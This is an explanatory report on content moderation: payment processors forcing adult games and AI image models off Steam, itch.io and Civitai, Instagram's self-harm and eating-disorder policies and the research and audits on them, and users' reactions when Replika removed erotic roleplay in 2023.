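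On July 11 the group published a letter asking PayPal, Visa, Mastercard, Discover, Paysafe and Japan Credit Bureau to stop processing payments for the platforms that hosted such games. That would have cut off sales of every other game on those platforms too. 404 Media asked the organizations that co-signed the letter whether they had tried to verify its claims, and they did not respond. *No Mercy* did exist, but itch.io had already banned it in April, and the evidence for hundreds of other such games is mainly the campaigners' own statements.

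Four days after the letter, Steam changed its guidelines to prohibit content that "may violate the rules and standards" of its payment processors. Gaming Amigos, a small gaming site that quoted the new wording, puts the number of games removed in the hundreds. A developer cannot easily check a game against this policy, because it depends on other companies' rules and how strictly those companies read them.

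On July 23 itch.io went further and hid every page tagged NSFW ("not safe for work", or adult material) from search and browsing, without warning creators. itch.io's *Update on NSFW content* (2025) explains that Steam approves each game before selling it, so Steam knew roughly what its games contained. Anyone can publish on itch.io, which had over 2 million pages and did not trust users' tags to identify particular themes. It was also a small company with limited ability to "push back", and losing PayPal would have stopped it from paying many of its creators.

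Estimates of how many works itch.io hid vary widely. 80 Level's *Itch.io Follows Steam in Caving to Payment Processors* says thousands, Gaming Amigos says tens of thousands, and the hey.paris blog post *We're all adults here* (2025) says over 17,000. That last figure would be less than 1% of the site's pages, but people who made adult games had nearly all their work hidden. The hidden pages still existed, and people who had already bought a work kept it in their libraries. The site also removed some pages permanently, without saying how many.

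Itch.io hid adult pages first and reviewed them afterwards, so it hid works that broke no rule along with any that did. This over-removal was deliberate, not the result of classifier error. Some developers also told 80 Level that itch.io had banned works with no sexual content. Such reports are hard to assess, and at least one prominent example was wrong. PC Gamer's *Itch.io deindexes NSFW games* initially listed the award-winning *Consume Me* as deindexed, until itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, explained that search had excluded the game since 2018 for an unrelated reason.

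Free adult works began to return to itch.io on July 31. They were easier to restore because they involve no sales for a bank or card network to object to. Paid works were to follow more slowly. GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025) reported that the site had stopped accepting Stripe for adult material and was looking for other processors. PC Gamer's *Itch.io releases list of the adult content* criticized the site's new list of prohibited themes for including some that are legal, and itch.io conceded that many of the items were debatable. Stevivor's *FTC slaps wrist of financial providers who helped to pull NSFW games* reported that most of the games banned from Steam were still missing in March 2026.

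### Why nobody admitted making the rule

Many players blamed Mastercard. Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), published on August 1, said the company had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game sites, and that it allowed "all lawful purchases". Valve, which owns Steam, gave a different account the same day in a statement to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). Valve said it had asked to speak to Mastercard, but Mastercard had not contacted it directly and had spoken to processors and their banks instead. According to Valve, the processors had rejected its policy of selling legal games, citing Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

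Both accounts could be accurate. If Mastercard writes a vague rule with a large fine, banks and processors will avoid anything that might break it, even if Mastercard never reviews a game. But Mastercard's claim to allow all lawful purchases is hard to reconcile with the rule, which prohibits offensive sales separately from illegal ones.

Stripe said its banking partners prevented it from supporting explicit content, even though card networks generally accept such content from registered merchants. Its statement, which Corcoran shared with users and PC Gamer's *Free adult NSFW content returns to itch.io* quotes, ruled out material "designed for sexual gratification" but said Stripe hoped to support adult content in future. Mastercard pointed to the law, Valve to its processors and Stripe to its banks, so a developer had no obvious place to appeal.

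Supporters of the campaign can fairly reply that a store has no duty to sell every legal game, and that Collective Shout was using an ordinary form of consumer pressure. That argument is stronger when customers can go elsewhere, but stores that depend on the same few payment companies are likely to remove the same games. The companies' reasons for objecting may also have little to do with whether a game harms anyone. In 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, a critic of the itch.io removals warned of damage to "the future of arts and communication". The article acknowledged that payment companies had also recently acted against AI models on Civitai that did harm people, because users had made sexual images of real people with them without those people's consent.

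### What Civitai banned before and after losing card payments

Civitai is a site where people share open-weight image models and pay to generate pictures. Much of what they made was pornographic. In spring 2025, at the request of a payment processor it did not name, Civitai banned content depicting incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily excretions. It also stopped creators from earning money from the likenesses of real people and made that material harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported.

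The processor dropped Civitai anyway. On May 20, Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that they had three days left to use a card to buy Buzz, its currency for generating images, or start a membership. The processor then withdrew a day early. Civitai promised bank transfers and cryptocurrency payments within a week, and a new card processor the following month.

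Finding a replacement payment processor required further concessions. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced on May 22 that the company would remove every model and image based on a real person, and called this a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. The ban covered politicians and celebrities as well as private individuals, and applied even to images suitable for children. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* notes that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, so pressure from payment companies may not fully explain the ban. But Civitai had chosen only to restrict such content a few weeks earlier, which suggests that the processor's departure brought the broader ban forward.

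This ban had a much clearer justification than the removal of drawn or written fiction. A pornographic image can harm the woman whose face appears in it even if the image is fake, and 404 Media had repeatedly documented people using Civitai's models to make such images. Removing the models made them harder to obtain, though some users had already saved copies to upload elsewhere. The rule also covered harmless pictures of public figures, but removing these was not strictly over-removal, since Civitai had chosen to prohibit them.

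Tensor.Art, another site that hosts image models, soon "temporarily" restricted pornographic material and depictions of celebrities because of its payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Users could not rely on either company's written policy, because the processor could demand a new one at any time. Partial concessions may also achieve little. Civitai gave up several categories of content and still lost its processor within weeks.

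### What US regulators and lawmakers have done

The US government began to object to such refusals in August 2025, though mostly for other reasons, when President Trump signed an executive order against "debanking", the denial of financial services to people because of their views or business. *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025) covers political and religious beliefs and also "lawful business activities", a phrase broad enough to include selling legal pornography. PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?* reports that a bank regulator later listed adult entertainment among nine industries whose access to banking services the largest US banks had restricted.

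On March 26, 2026, the chairman of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, sent letters warning PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard that it might be illegal to deny service in a way that conflicted with their own terms or with customers' reasonable expectations. He also warned Mastercard not to tolerate unlawful debanking by the banks on its network. PC Gamer thought this came close to describing what had happened to Steam.

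The letters probably would not help a developer of adult games. Phillips, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry*, read them as a warning about political and religious discrimination. Payments Dive noted that the agency had cited no specific violations by the four companies. A processor whose terms already exclude pornography would also be following those terms if it turned away an adult site.

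Since June 9, 2026, a rule from the OCC and FDIC (2026), two of the main US bank regulators, has barred them from penalizing a bank over "reputation risk", the chance that a customer will make the bank look bad. The Federal Reserve had proposed a matching rule in February but had not finished it by April, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026). The OCC and FDIC rule gives banks one less reason to refuse adult businesses, but banks can still refuse them because the rule places no obligations on the banks themselves (Compliance Alliance, *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*). Mastercard can also still fine a bank for damaging the Mastercard brand.

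A Senate bill, the Fair Access to Banking Act, would go further by stopping card networks from discriminating against qualified customers for political or reputational reasons, according to its sponsor, Senator Kevin Cramer. It would also let people sue over violations, giving rejected merchants the outside review that Mastercard's rules do not provide. As of May 2026, PolicyRisk's *Fair Access to Banking Act* still listed the bill as only introduced.

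## Instagram's rules on self-harm and eating-disorder content

Instagram tightened its rules on self-harm in 2012, when posts promoting eating disorders had become a problem on several sites, and again in 2019, after a 14-year-old girl's death became a political issue in Britain. Both times it tried to remove posts that encourage self-harm while still letting people describe their own experience of it. Payment companies had little visible influence on the history of these rules.

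### The 2012 hashtag blocks

In April 2012 Instagram banned accounts, images and hashtags devoted to "glorifying, promoting, or encouraging self-harm", a category that included eating disorders. Anyone who urged others to injure themselves or embrace an eating disorder could lose their account without warning, as The Next Web (2012) reported. The ban exempted open discussion and accounts about recovery. Instagram also made some popular hashtags for extreme weight loss unsearchable, and planned to add warnings and links to sources of help for other hashtags.

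People could still add a blocked hashtag to a post. The block only stopped strangers from finding the post by searching for that tag.

Stevie Chancellor, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, and colleagues studied how users responded. They examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 in pro-eating-disorder communities, which treat eating disorders as a reasonable way to live. They started with 17 hashtags that Instagram had blocked or put behind a warning, and looked for altered spellings. People almost stopped using the blocked tags, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), but they invented an average of 40 variants for each original, and 107 for one of them. The variants got 15% to 30% more likes and comments than the originals. Posts with the variants also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts by the wider community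 of people with eating disorders.

The results show that people evaded the block, but not that it increased interest in eating disorders, although the university's headline also claimed that banning words "makes it worse". The people who bothered to learn a new spelling were probably the most committed, and their posts may always have attracted more attention. Suppose 50 casual posts get 8 likes each and 50 committed posts get 12 each, for an average of 10. If a block drives away only the casual users, the average rises 20% to 12, even though total likes fall from 1,000 to 600 and nobody has become more engaged. To find out whether the block did harm, researchers would need to know how many people left and what happened to similar communities whose tags Instagram did not block.

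In a follow-up study of more than two million pro-eating-disorder posts, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) found that the evasion continued, with altered spellings becoming more frequent over time.

Ambiguous hashtags are riskier for a company to block than misspelled ones because plenty of innocent people may use them too. Moreno and colleagues (2016) studied such tags, which mean something to people who self-harm and little to anyone else. They collected posts carrying one of these tags over 12 days and used the posts to identify ten ambiguous tags. *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram* (Picardo, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) gives the small sample as 225 posts, while *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (Marchant, Hawton and colleagues, 2021) gives it as 201. Search results for one phrase that described the whole community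 rose from about 900,000 to 1.5 million between two counts. Only a third of the relevant tags triggered Instagram's warning.

Instagram told KNKX, a Seattle radio station, that it removed posts celebrating self-harm when users reported them. Enforcement therefore depended on users, but few knew how to report such posts. Picardo and colleagues summarize a survey of American college students with Instagram accounts in which fewer than 20% knew that Instagram had a tool for reporting self-harm posts. Members of a community that had invented a spelling to avoid attention were also unlikely to report one another.

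### Molly Russell's death and the 2019 bans

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. Her parents later said she had followed several accounts about self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. In early 2019 Matt Hancock, the UK health secretary, warned technology companies that he would use the law if they did not protect young users. Fortune (2019) pointed out on February 4 that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, promised changes only after that warning. His first plan was to train staff to spot self-harm images, cover them with "sensitivity screens" and offer support to people who seemed to be struggling.

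Three days later he announced that Instagram would remove all graphic images of self-harm, whatever the reason for posting them. Instagram had always prohibited posts that encouraged self-harm, but it had allowed people to show their own injuries as an "admission" because experts had said this could help them get support. Mosseri (2019), in *Changes We're Making to Do More to Support and Protect*, explained that Instagram had concentrated on the person posting and needed to think more about everyone who saw the picture. The experts Instagram consulted still wanted young people to have somewhere to talk about self-harm, but had advised that graphic images could unintentionally promote it.

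Molly's father, Ian Russell, called the decision "encouraging" and asked other platforms to follow, according to The Jakarta Post (2019).

That autumn Instagram extended the ban to fiction. It prohibited drawings, memes and scenes from films or comics that showed self-harm or suicide graphically. It also began to remove pictures of materials or methods associated with self-harm, even if nobody in the picture was hurt. In *Taking More Steps To Keep The People Who Use Instagram Safe*, Mosseri (2019) announced the extension on October 27 but gave no separate reason for including fiction. The argument about graphic photographs may also apply to a realistic drawing, though it is weaker for a comic strip about the artist's recovery.

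The timing suggests that political pressure mattered more than new research. Molly had died more than a year earlier, and content had been getting past the hashtag blocks for nearly seven years, but Instagram went from sensitivity screens to a ban in three days, soon after a minister threatened to use the law. The expert review it cited was presumably real, and the advice was reasonable, but Instagram could have asked for it earlier.

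### How Instagram tried to separate recovery from encouragement

The 2012 rule depended on what an account was for. A reviewer had to decide whether someone was promoting an eating disorder or describing one, often from a photograph and a few words. Since 2019 the rule has depended more on what the picture shows. Instagram now removes a graphic image even if the caption is about recovery. Reviewers can apply this rule more consistently because they don't have to guess at motives, but it removes some of the posts that the earlier rule was meant to protect.

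Instagram created a middle category for pictures that are not graphic, such as those of healed scars. It leaves them up but keeps them out of search, hashtag pages, recommendations and the Explore tab, where people find posts from accounts they do not follow. Mosseri wrote that removing them could stigmatize or isolate someone who had posted as a cry for help. Followers can still see the picture and respond. But a teenager who posts about her scars in the hope of meeting others in recovery will be harder for them to find, because most of them do not follow her yet.

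There is a good reason to limit who sees a picture instead of trying to classify it. Young people told Mosseri that the same image could help someone one day and be "triggering the next". If so, even someone who knew exactly what the poster intended would not know what effect the post would have. OpenAI has a similar problem when a distressed person asks ChatGPT about self-harm, though it at least knows who the audience is.

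Some users thought that even the milder restrictions treated them as a danger to others. Happiful, a mental health magazine, quoted one who objected to Instagram "labelling people based on their skin" and posted a picture in protest, expecting Instagram to censor it. In a thesis based partly on in-depth interviews, Wadham (2025) argues that regulators accept posts only if they tell a particular story of recovery, and that it is a mistake to divide users into active people improving their health and passive victims who need protection. The thesis makes a fair point about people whose recovery is slow or uneven, but it does not settle what a company should recommend to a 14-year-old who has never posted anything.

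People can also use recovery hashtags to find posts that promote eating disorders. Instagram once blocked an eating-disorder recovery tag, presumably because people were attaching it to harmful posts. A BBC investigation in 2018 found that someone who typed only part of the tag was shown similar tags that led to pro-eating-disorder material. Testers got the same result in 2025, according to Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). So the block had made it harder for people in recovery to find each other, while a well-known way to find the harmful posts stayed open for seven years.

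In 2016, the Georgia Tech researchers had suggested that Instagram instead let people search for the tags, but show links to help organizations first and suggest recovery-related terms in the search box.

### The coroner's finding in 2022

The inquest into Molly's death ended on September 30, 2022. An inquest in England establishes how someone died but does not decide who is legally liable. The senior coroner, Andrew Walker, thought it would not be "safe" to call the death a suicide, according to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster. He concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". Dyer (2022), in *Social media content contributed to teenager’s death*, reported that no earlier British inquest had found that social media posts contributed to a suicide.

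In the six months before her death, Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. That is about 13%, or between 11 and 12 a day. She may have seen many more, since people scroll past most posts without saving, sharing or liking them. Elizabeth Lagone, a Meta executive, told the inquest she believed the posts Molly had seen were safe. Pinterest's representative, Judson Hoffman, said his site had not been safe when Molly used it.

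In *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, Walker wrote that algorithms had produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which Molly had not asked for. He said some of this material romanticized self-harm, some discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped, and some portrayed her condition as one from which nobody recovers. He found it likely that the material had worsened her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

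Walker found that online material had contributed to the death of a girl who already had a depressive illness. He did not find that it was the only cause, or estimate how many other young people it affects. His finding is serious, but narrower than campaigners have sometimes suggested. Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025) describes it as the first time that platforms "have been held directly responsible for the death of a child". The foundation is a suicide prevention charity set up in Molly's memory and chaired by her father.

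Walker's six concerns were mainly about how the platforms were built. The platforms did not separate children from adults, check ages at sign-up or match content to a user's age. Algorithms supplied content together with advertisements. Parents could not see or control what a child was viewing, or link the child's account to their own. A ban on graphic images addresses none of these concerns directly, and much of what Walker described, such as a long run of hopeless posts, would contain nothing graphic.

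Walker sent his report to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter, and all of them replied (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Molly Russell*, 2022). Ian Russell called the companies' replies "underwhelming and unsurprising" and said only regulation would end their inertia (Malay Mail, 2023). Walker had also recommended that the government consider legislation and an independent regulator. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, now has that role under the Online Safety Act, and its rules for protecting children came into force in July 2025.

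### Effects on people who see or post self-harm images

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Arendt and colleagues (2019), who surveyed 1,000 people aged 18 to 29 and later surveyed 729 of them again. Forty-three percent of participants had seen self-harm content on Instagram, mostly by accident. Those who had seen it were more likely to report suicidal thoughts, self-harm and emotional disturbance, even after the researchers accounted for similar material from other sources. Picardo and colleagues reviewed ten studies of self-harm on Instagram and found that only this one examined whether seeing posts was related to self-harm offline.

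Surveying people twice rather than once lets researchers check whether exposure came before the harm, but it doesn't establish that exposure caused it. A person who is becoming more distressed may see more self-harm posts because of what they search for or linger on, and may also be more likely to self-harm later for reasons unconnected with Instagram. All the participants had volunteered online, and more than a quarter dropped out between the two surveys, so they may not represent young adults in general. Picardo and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say it cannot support a causal claim.

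According to the Molly Rose Foundation, the same survey found that a third of participants harmed themselves in the same or a similar way after seeing self-harm on Instagram. This is presumably a third of those who had seen such posts, since fewer than half of the participants had. It is the most worrying result, because people reported imitating what they saw, not just feeling worse. But they were judging their own motives in retrospect, and some might have hurt themselves anyway.

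Interviews give a better idea of why people post. For *I just finally wanted to belong somewhere* (2020), Brown, Fischer and colleagues approached 100 German-speaking Instagram users who had posted pictures of their own injuries and interviewed 59 of them through the app's messages. Their average age was under 17. Thirty-six gave social reasons for posting their first picture, such as wanting to belong to a group or to tell someone about an injury they hid at home. One wanted "ANYONE" to notice how urgently they needed help.

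All participants had received both kind and unkind comments, and 24 said people had harassed them, in some cases by telling them to kill themselves. Eighteen said other people's pictures triggered an urge to injure themselves. Seven said such pictures made them want to stop, though the effect did not last. More than half had received more attention for pictures of injuries than for their other pictures, which could encourage someone lonely to post another.

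Half of the participants had received offers of help from other users, but only about 15% of those participants thought the resulting conversations had done any good. None said that posting had led them to professional help. This weakens one of Instagram's reasons for allowing such images before 2019, that sharing them connects people with support. Participants mostly found company. That may matter a great deal to a teenager with nobody else to tell, and a ban removes it without replacing it. The interviews cannot show whether the ban did more good than harm, because the researchers found their participants through pictures posted in 2016, before the ban.

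Marchant and colleagues found a similar mixture of benefits and harms in 19 studies of self-harm images and videos across several platforms. Some young people felt less alone, or looked at pictures as a substitute for hurting themselves. Others learned new methods or came to see self-harm as normal. There was some evidence of imitation, but studies that tracked changes over time did not support it. A later review by Susi and colleagues, cited by the Molly Rose Foundation, concluded that the harmful effects currently predominate.

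Marchant and colleagues stopped searching for studies on February 20, 2019, 13 days after Instagram announced its ban, so their review doesn't cover the ban's effects. They called for research on whether posting restrictions work and whether they do harm. Existing research offers more support for limiting how much self-harm content Instagram shows to people who didn't seek it than for deleting what someone posts to friends. In the 2019 survey, most of those who had seen self-harm content had come across it by accident, while the benefits the interviewees described came from contact they had sought.

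### Removal figures and Teen Accounts

When Mosseri extended the ban in October 2019, he said that in the three months after the February change, Instagram had acted on more than 834,000 pieces of content, twice as many as before, and had found over 77% of them before anyone reported them. These figures are a poor guide to what users still saw. They combine posts that Instagram removed with posts that it only blurred or made harder to find. A broader rule also produces more removals even if the software is no better at finding content that breaks it.

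The 77% means that Instagram's systems found about 642,000 of the 834,000 items it acted on, and users reported the rest. It doesn't mean that Instagram found 77% of all the self-harm content on the site. The published figure would be 77% whether the site had 2 million such items, of which Instagram had acted on about 42%, or 10 million, of which it had acted on about 8%.

In September 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts and said it would enroll every teenager on Instagram automatically. Under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. According to Fairplay, an American child advocacy group, the accounts are private by default and use the strictest level of Instagram's Sensitive Content Control, which limits what its algorithms recommend. Parents who turn on supervision can see whom their child has messaged in the past week and which topics the child has chosen to see. Molly Rose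 Foundation reports that Instagram also told families it would no longer recommend suicide and self-harm content to children. As announced, these changes address several of the coroner's concerns much more directly than the 2019 bans did.

They also came just before a US congressional hearing on the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms responsible for reducing harm to minors. Fairplay thinks the timing was "almost certainly not coincidental". Fairplay supports the bill, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the timing does resemble that of 2019.

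### What outside audits found in 2025

Molly Rose Foundation tested Instagram before and after the introduction of Teen Accounts. For the 2025 audit, researchers set up an account in the guise of a 15-year-old British girl and used it to look at posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. They then watched 300 Reels, Instagram's short videos, in the order the algorithm recommended them. They separately examined 460 of the most popular posts carrying hashtags associated with these subjects. The foundation had done much the same in 2023, and one post could fall into several categories:

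| Content of the posts | Reels, 2023 | Reels, 2025 | Hashtag posts, 2023 | Hashtag posts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes or glorifies suicide or self-harm | 13% | 8% | 13% | 5% |
| Refers to suicide methods | 14% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Refers to thoughts of suicide or self-harm | 55% | 44% | 19% | 14% |
| Intense depression, misery or despair | 99% | 97% | 48% | 47% |
| Any of these ("likely to be harmful") | 99% | 97% | 48% | 47% |
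| Number of posts examined | 100 | 300 | 564 | 460 |

The foundation's headline result was that 97% of recommended Reels were likely to be harmful. In every column, the total equals the figure for depression and despair, so the 97% mostly measures how much despairing material the algorithm recommended. Much of it probably broke no Instagram rule. The foundation argues that such videos are dangerous in large numbers even if each one alone is not, which is very close to what the coroner described. The 8% figure, or about 24 videos out of 300, is a better measure of how well Instagram enforces its ban on encouragement, and it is still high given that the company says it doesn't recommend any.

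The first audit covered only 100 Reels, so the fall from 13% to 8% could easily be due to chance, as could the rise in references to suicide methods. The fall from 13% to 5% in hashtag posts is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. By 2025 Instagram had also made all the hashtags from the 2023 audit unsearchable, and the foundation credited it for this. But the two audits may therefore have used different tags, which would make the comparison less exact. Instagram seems to have become better at stopping people from finding self-harm content than at not recommending it.

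The foundation acknowledges that its account did not behave like a typical teenager's. The account had already shown an interest in these subjects, so the audit estimates what Instagram recommends to girls who look at such posts, not to girls in general. Testing this is sensible because those girls are most at risk. Meta rejected the audit's "limited methodology", but according to Fairplay, Meta gave no data of its own.

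Molly Rose Foundation's *Children’s exposure to suicide, self-harm, depression and eating disorder content* (2025) gives a better idea of what ordinary teenagers see. It reports on a survey the foundation commissioned of 1,897 people aged 13 to 17 across the UK, shortly before Ofcom's new rules took effect. It reports that 37% had seen "high risk" content on at least one of six platforms in the past week, including 17% who had seen high-risk self-harm content and 12% who had seen content promoting eating disorders. Among people who spent between 30 minutes and two hours on each platform, 13% had seen any high-risk content on Instagram, compared with 31% on TikTok and 29% on X.

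Instagram therefore looks considerably better in the survey than in the audit, though 13% in a single week is still a large number of children. Both results can be correct if most teenagers see little of this material while a few who show an interest see almost nothing else. The survey fits this pattern, since 68% of teenagers with low wellbeing had seen high-risk content on some platform, compared with 20% of those with high wellbeing. The foundation says this "clearly points" to algorithms targeting vulnerable children. The algorithms may well do this, but unhappy teenagers may also search for such posts more often, remember them better, or feel worse after seeing them.

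Fairplay's audit, published in September 2025 with several other groups, tested whether Instagram's safety features worked as Meta had described. Researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy, a project at two American universities, carried it out with Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineer. They created accounts for fictional teenagers, parents and ill-intentioned strangers and tried 47 of the 53 items on Meta's list of safety tools. They rated 30 as ineffective or no longer available, nine as useful but limited, and eight as working fully as described. All eight features meant to reduce sensitive content were among the 30 rated ineffective or unavailable.

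Instagram's search protections failed when testers slightly misspelled searches about self-harm or eating disorders, and the app recommended accounts devoted to them. On the same screen, Meta's AI assistant correctly identified the subject of the misspelled search, so Meta evidently had software that could interpret typing errors but did not apply it to search results. Fairplay suspected that Instagram was still relying on a narrow list of prohibited terms, an approach that users had defeated after 2012. Autocomplete also suggested harmful searches before testers finished typing them, and after they opened one of the results, other parts of the app began to recommend similar content.

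The count of 30 failures out of 47 is a less precise measure of Instagram's overall record than it looks. It counts a reminder to take a break the same as a filter for self-harm content, and it includes features that Meta had replaced or withdrawn. The testers were also, rightly, looking for weaknesses, so their results can't show how often a real teenager encounters them. Meta said the audit misrepresented its work on teen safety, according to Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. But the scoring doesn't easily explain the repeated failures in simple searches.

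When the testers linked a teenager's account to a supervising parent's, the parent's overview did not show that Instagram had recommended violent or self-harm material to the child, so parents may not have known about it. Fairplay urged regulators to ask Meta what percentage of teenagers report unwanted self-harm content each quarter, and how many people see a prohibited post before Instagram removes it.

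## Replika and Character.AI: sudden changes to AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use mainly for company. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI give each chatbot a name and a personality, and some people talk to the same one for years, which makes a change of content policy unusually personal. When Instagram removes a photograph, the person who posted it can see that Instagram did so. A companion app applies a new rule through the character's own replies, so a user may experience a new filter as their partner becoming cold toward them.

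Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes that people decide whether a changed AI is still the same one by weighing its appearance and voice, its usual behavior and their shared history, and that some details count far more than others. The theory is mainly about future robots and remains largely untested, but it would explain why users can feel that a filter on one kind of message has replaced the whole character. A user who knew their companion by its affection could lose what mattered to them even if the app kept the companion's name, face and memories.

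### Replika's seven weeks without erotic roleplay

Replika, owned by the San Francisco company Luka, has been available since 2016. Basic conversation is free. In 2023, a subscription costing $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life let users make the chatbot a partner or spouse and exchange sexual messages with it, which users called erotic roleplay. Luka's description of the spouse option invited people to "exchange vows and roleplay married life", according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). About half of users had a romantic relationship with their Replika. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said she had never meant it to be an "adult toy" and that few people used it as one (Business Insider, 2023). Her account is hard to reconcile with Luka's sale of erotic roleplay as a paid feature.

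On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, citing reports that minors could get sexual content from Replika. Luka had 20 days to meet the authority's requirements or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. The concern about minors was reasonable. The Debrief describes a study of 29 people who used Replika's romantic mode, the youngest of whom was 16.

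Luka strengthened its age checks, but it also removed erotic roleplay for everyone, including adults outside Italy. The order may not have been the only reason, since Vice had reported shortly before the removal on complaints that some Replikas had become "unbearably sexually aggressive". Luka gave users no warning, and many did not know why the change had happened or whether it was permanent.

One of them, a man named Butterworth, had spent three years with a Replika called Lily Rose and had marked them as married in the app. In early February, according to Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), it began to rebuff him. Other users got the blunt reply "let's change the subject". People on Reddit wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

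On March 24 Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before February 1 could switch back to the earlier version. She wrote that Luka had to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Newer accounts would get no erotic content. The full ban had lasted seven weeks, much less time than Tumblr's ban on nudity but longer than the six days OnlyFans took to abandon its planned ban.

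The sign-up date separated users who had lost erotic roleplay from those who had never had it. It did not separate adults from minors, since a teenager could have opened an account in January and a 60-year-old in April. Luka evidently thought refusing erotic roleplay to new customers would be far easier than taking it away from old ones. If so, a permissive rule becomes harder to reverse the longer a company keeps it, because more users have formed attachments under it.

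In April 2025, after Luka had removed erotic roleplay, Italy's data protection authority fined the company €5 million for breaching European data protection law. Until February 2, 2023, Luka had identified no legal basis for processing users' data and had no age checks, although it said the service excluded minors. Technical tests also found deficiencies in the later age checks, according to datepersonale.md, the website of Moldova's data protection authority. Banning erotic roleplay does not fix any of these problems. The notice of the fine, Garante privacy's *AI*, mentions a pending court challenge and announces a new investigation into how Luka trained its model.

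It is unclear whether Replika still applies the 2023 rule on erotic content. The business survived the dispute. In July 2023 Replika reported 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers, according to *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023). Without comparable figures from January, we can't tell how many people left.

### What users wrote after the removal

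De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people made in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. They used software to label each post as positive, negative or neutral and to identify emotions such as anger and sadness. They also searched for terms related to mental health and for the word "refund", which they treated as a sign that users valued the product less.

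| Measure | Before February 3 | From February 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |

Negative posts rose sixfold, but total posts rose fourfold, so the negative share grew from about 25% to 38%. That is still a large change, and the researchers found nothing similar in the same weeks of 2022 or after an ordinary Replika update in June 2023. Posts about mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, while posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, so complaints about money were much more common than signs of a crisis.

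The software made mistakes, such as labeling many jokes and sarcastic posts as joyful. Two of the researchers therefore read 100 posts that it had labeled as sad. They judged that 65 expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing the Replika. The Italian order became public on the date that divides the two periods, so some users may have been afraid that the whole service would close, but most of the sad posts they read were about what had happened to the user's own companion.

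The forum data can't show how the typical user reacted, because people who join a Replika forum are probably more attached than most, and those who post during a dispute are probably the most upset. A post that mentions depression also doesn't establish that the user was clinically depressed. Negative posts stayed unusually common for nearly a month, but the data end on February 28, so the effect may have lasted longer, and the study can't show whether the return of erotic roleplay in March helped. It also can't separate the effect of losing the feature from the effect of how Luka handled the change. Users might have reacted less strongly to the same rule if Luka had given them a month's notice and an explanation.

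### Surveys and experiments on losing a companion

In one survey, the same researchers asked 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit to rate their closeness to their Replika, their satisfaction with it and the support it gave them. On all three measures, the users rated it above a close friend and below a close family member.

Another 120 users imagined losing various things forever and rated statements such as "I would mourn the loss" from 0 to 100. Replika averaged 64 for mourning, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. Users rated disappointment separately, and on that measure Replika scored about the same as a favorite app. This suggests that they were not just using "mourn" as a strong word for annoyance. But people often misjudge how they would feel after a loss, and Kuyda helped recruit this group through Replika's official channels, which probably attracted loyal customers.

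To test cause and effect, the researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some, chosen at random, read that their companion had become cold and rejected attempts to spend time together, while the others read that it had not changed. Half of each group also read that they could return to the old version.

Average mourning was 8 when nothing changed and 51 when the companion became cold. Giving people the option to go back reduced the average from 51 to 39. This supports Kuyda's decision to restore the old version, but people still mourned a good deal when they could undo the change. Offering the option when nothing had changed raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

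Another experiment, with 302 companion users, found that even improvements could disturb people. The average mourning score was 14 when the companion did not change, 21 when it understood language better, and 40 when it could also love more than 600 other users at the same time. So a company cannot assume that users will welcome a more capable model.

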